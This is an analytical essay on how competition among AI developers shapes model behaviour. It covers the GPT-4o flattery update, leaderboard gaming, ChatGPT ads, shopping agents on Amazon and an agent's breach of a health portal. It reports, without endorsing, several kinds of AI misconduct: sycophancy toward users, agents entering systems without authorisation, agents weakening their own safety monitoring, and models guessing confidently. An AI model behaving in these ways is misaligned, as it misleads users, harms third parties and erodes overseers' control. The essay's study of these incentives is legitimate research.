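People who use an AI assistant see one answer and rarely find out what a better assistant would have written, much like the Anthropic employees who couldn't tell that a weaker agent had got them worse prices. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others compete for these users and have to tune their systems on things they can count: how often users approve of an answer, where a model stands in public rankings, how often people come back, what advertisers pay, and how many tasks an agent finishes without supervision.

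### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost at once that it praised them too much. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean telling users what they want to hear.

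OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI chooses their weights, much as Facebook chooses the weights in its feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

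Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer about the café 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.82 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, even if nobody wanted a flattering model.

The update did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured before the launch:

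| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small number of users | They liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's specialists | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

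Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead with the new version because users in the trial liked it.

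By Sunday, OpenAI had realized its mistake. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Altman called that version too sycophantic as well, but OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose recent gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, a less flattering default, until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT made ill, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but this may be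 partly because people who are already struggling use chatbots more.

### Did competition make ChatGPT more flattering?

By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. But a company with no rivals would also want users to return, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost almost nothing to collect. Anthropic faced the same competition and had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. On the published evidence, the April update therefore mostly fails the test for attributing a change to competition.

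The evidence for competition is much stronger from October. That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. While pushing for more usage, OpenAI also tightened one of the limits that month, announcing changes that made replies that broke its mental health guidelines 65% less common.

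Some of the pressure came directly from customers. Many disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from the model's fans. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, so OpenAI had little business to lose by ignoring the protests.

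### Climbing a public leaderboard

Users' preferences also decide a closely watched ranking. Chatbot Arena, later called LM Arena and now Arena, shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

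On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests with the lower-ranked one.

*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025), describes how OpenAI came to care about its Arena score. Engineers trained early versions of GPT-4o heavily on ChatGPT users' choices between side-by-side responses. These versions were hardly better at science or reasoning, but visitors to Arena loved one that appeared there anonymously. Arena collects the same kind of judgment as OpenAI's own comparisons, so a developer that trains on users' choices can "max out the score", as someone who worked on the model put it.

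Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. If each version's measured score β̂ includes some luck, the best of *N* scores is too high on average:

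E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ].

Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting that margin. The two sides also disagree about how much picking helps. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears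 as new votes come in.

A rough calculation gives a figure between these. Each copy's score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of around 10. The luckiest of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high, enough to pass several competitors until new votes corrected the score.

Testing 27 versions also gives a developer an advantage that new votes can't remove. If the versions really differ, the developer learns which one Arena's visitors like best, and that version will keep its high score. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. Arena's reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a developer that can quietly withdraw its low scores has a strong incentive to game the system. A version can also win votes for the wrong reasons, as GPT-4o's April update did in OpenAI's trial.

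Arena's data can also help, because some prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test |
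|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena's questions but didn't improve on the general test. Arena points out that another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show a gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard results closely track Arena's rankings. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which sells competing models and suspected Arena of showing them too rarely, while Arena was defending its own product.

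Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It also promised that if a developer tests more than 10 versions at once, the score will be marked provisional until it has 2,000 new votes from after the release. These changes address luck and unequal access, but developers can still choose whichever version pleases voters most.

Optimizing for leaderboard rankings can be attributed to competition more clearly than optimizing for thumbs ratings can. A company without rivals could still ask users which answers they like, but it would have no competing models to outrank. Moving up a leaderboard is also a pure case of business stealing, since one model can rise only if another falls.

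### OpenAI's code red

In November 2025, Google's new Gemini 3 model overtook OpenAI on the leaderboard. On December 1, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. According to Low, the first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and Altman said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Such signals had contributed to the flattery in April. OpenAI believed it had since solved the worst of that problem, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced users' feedback with expert review and safety systems.

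The memo is the best evidence so far that competition changed what an AI assistant optimizes. In it, Altman responded to a particular rival by telling staff which measure to improve. Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2. A company without rivals would have had less reason to hurry, although investors might still have been impatient. The Journal's report doesn't show that ChatGPT became more flattering as a result, and no published test compares its behavior just before and after the memo.

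### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

Competition initially kept ads out of ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI had been counting on some of the delayed projects to help it break even by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). Delaying ads resembles a feed operator showing fewer ads to attract a competitor's users.

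The delay was short. On January 16, 2026, Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, announced that ads were coming and would not influence ChatGPT's answers (PPC Land). They launched in February and grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Early results encouraging, expansion beyond the US planned |
| August 31 | $1 billion a year at the current rate |
| October 21 | 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers so far |
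| Early December | $3 billion a year at the current rate, up from $2 billion before the holidays |

The August and October figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The December figures come from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The jump to $3 billion followed Cyber Monday, so it may not last. Even $2 billion is small for a company that expects about $35 billion in revenue this year. It comes to less than $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

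OpenAI keeps the system that picks ChatGPT's ads separate from the one that writes its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to nominate candidates. The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a recommendation inside an answer, but OpenAI could still tune the answers so that people ask more questions, which would create more places for ads.

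Suppose an answer costs 0.3 cents to produce and an ad beside it earns 0.5 cents. Another question from a flat-fee subscriber then costs OpenAI 0.3 cents, so the company mainly wants the subscriber to renew. Another question from a free user earns 0.2 cents after costs, so ads give the company a direct reason to lengthen conversations, which subscriptions alone don't. In its March update, OpenAI reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These are the company's own measures from the first weeks, and they probably wouldn't show a gradual change in how ChatGPT answers.

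A monopolist would sell ads too, so advertising itself can't be attributed to competition. But competition may have made OpenAI's need for ad revenue more urgent by reducing its financial slack. The company had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of chips and data centers, then missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Competition seems to have delayed ads by a few weeks and then made them harder for OpenAI to do without.

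### Agents on other people's websites

A flattering answer mostly harms the person who asked the question. An *agent*, which uses websites and other software to carry out a task, can also harm people who never chose to use it. It can enter a system against the owner's wishes, overload a website with requests, or leave mistakes in someone else's records, such as bookings that nobody intends to keep.

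Customers want agents that finish the job. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and 10 tasks lead to a page the agent has no permission to open. The first agent stops at all 10 pages and finishes 90 tasks. The second gets past six of them and finishes 96, so it looks better to anyone who compares completion rates. If the developer subtracted ten points for each unauthorized entry, the second agent would score 36, and training would discourage such entries. Site owners can't influence that penalty unless they can sue the developer or complain to a regulator.

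Server load could become a problem in the same way. If 10,000 shoppers each look at 10 pages before buying something, shops have to serve 100,000 pages. If their agents check 100 pages each, the shops serve a million pages for the same 10,000 sales. A developer whose agent searches more widely might win customers from its rivals while the shops pay for the extra traffic. Agents in the simulated Magentic market contacted only a few sellers each, so this may not be a problem yet.

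### Amazon against Perplexity

The main legal dispute over unwanted access is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user. Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026) dates the start of the public fight to November 2025. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

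On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent. It found Amazon unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

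Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling covers only the temporary ban, and the main lawsuit was still going on in August (Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

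Amazon is an unusual third party because it is also a competitor. It sells ads to the people who browse its shop, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle may ignore those ads. Agents with access to every shop also make it easier for customers to compare prices. A small website that gains nothing from agents' visits has a stronger complaint than Amazon does, but the reasoning that protects Perplexity could also protect agents that visit that site. The case also doesn't show that competition led Perplexity to send its agent to Amazon. A company whose shopping agent had no rivals would also want access to one of the world's largest retailers.

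### The breach of an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

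The breach clearly harmed outsiders, since neither the government nor the people in its records had chosen the agent. But no published evidence links it to competition. Documents showing that OpenAI had skipped a test or removed a limit to keep up with Anthropic would be such evidence. A company without rivals could have trained the same agent, and would have been just as keen to avoid bad publicity afterwards.

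Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Later that month OpenAI described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News (October 2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. We might expect over-persistence from an objective that rewards finishing tasks and has too few penalties, but the cause could be something else.

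### Business buyers, lawsuits and inspectors

Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, has been OpenAI's most damaging competitor in 2026. Its annualized revenue passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* describes how OpenAI responded by moving towards coding tools and business customers.

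Businesses should be harder to win with flattery, because an employee who runs a program soon finds out whether it works. Competition for business customers therefore weakens the incentive to flatter. It may strengthen the incentive to ignore side effects, since these customers pay for finished tasks and won't necessarily notice if an agent left a mess in someone else's database.

Liability can make developers count such costs. Five families had brought wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025. In Tsoy's model of AI companies, firms that pay for their own accidents invest more in safety when they compete. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may weaken this incentive for agents, because the developer may be harder to sue for unwanted entry to a website if the user is the one who enters it.

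The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News (October 2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios (October 2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices is better suited to addressing flattery and false safety claims than harm to people who aren't customers.

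Both companies have let in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had been given access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The timing suggests that companies may also compete to look trustworthy, but the FTC's inquiry was already under way and could explain both announcements.

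### When a rival releases something riskier

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the safeguards they intend to apply to models with dangerous abilities. Safeguards can delay a release or make a product less useful, so some frameworks take rivals' actions into account.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

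Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025 version) notes that Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Developers revise these documents often, so the terms may have changed since.

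The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution protects few people once a similar system is available without safeguards. The danger is that each release gives the next developer an excuse to weaken its own safeguards. OpenAI's last condition limits that danger, because if every developer followed it, safeguards could fall towards those of the most careless company but not below them. The clause passes the attribution test because it applies only if there is a rival.

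Developers don't always respond to competition by speeding up. In early December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic was delaying its next big training run until at least January.

### Some models guess far more than others

If competition pushed every developer in the same direction, we would expect their models to share faults. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In most of the rest, the model admitted that it didn't know.

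| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The first figure comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Astra and Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, while Carbon ran at high effort.

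A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. If a model doesn't know the answers to 400 questions but can guess one in ten correctly, guessing adds 40 points to its score. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guesses lower the score by 320 points. Developers that compete on the first kind of test have a reason to let their models guess, while customers who have to fix the mistakes would prefer the second kind.

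All three companies compete for many of the same customers, yet their results range from 4% to 59%. Competition evidently leaves them a lot of room to choose, though the test can't show why they chose differently. The gap is large enough to matter to a buyer. If two models each failed to correctly answer 400 of 1,000 questions, the one with Astra's rate would give 236 wrong answers and the one with Argon's would give 16.
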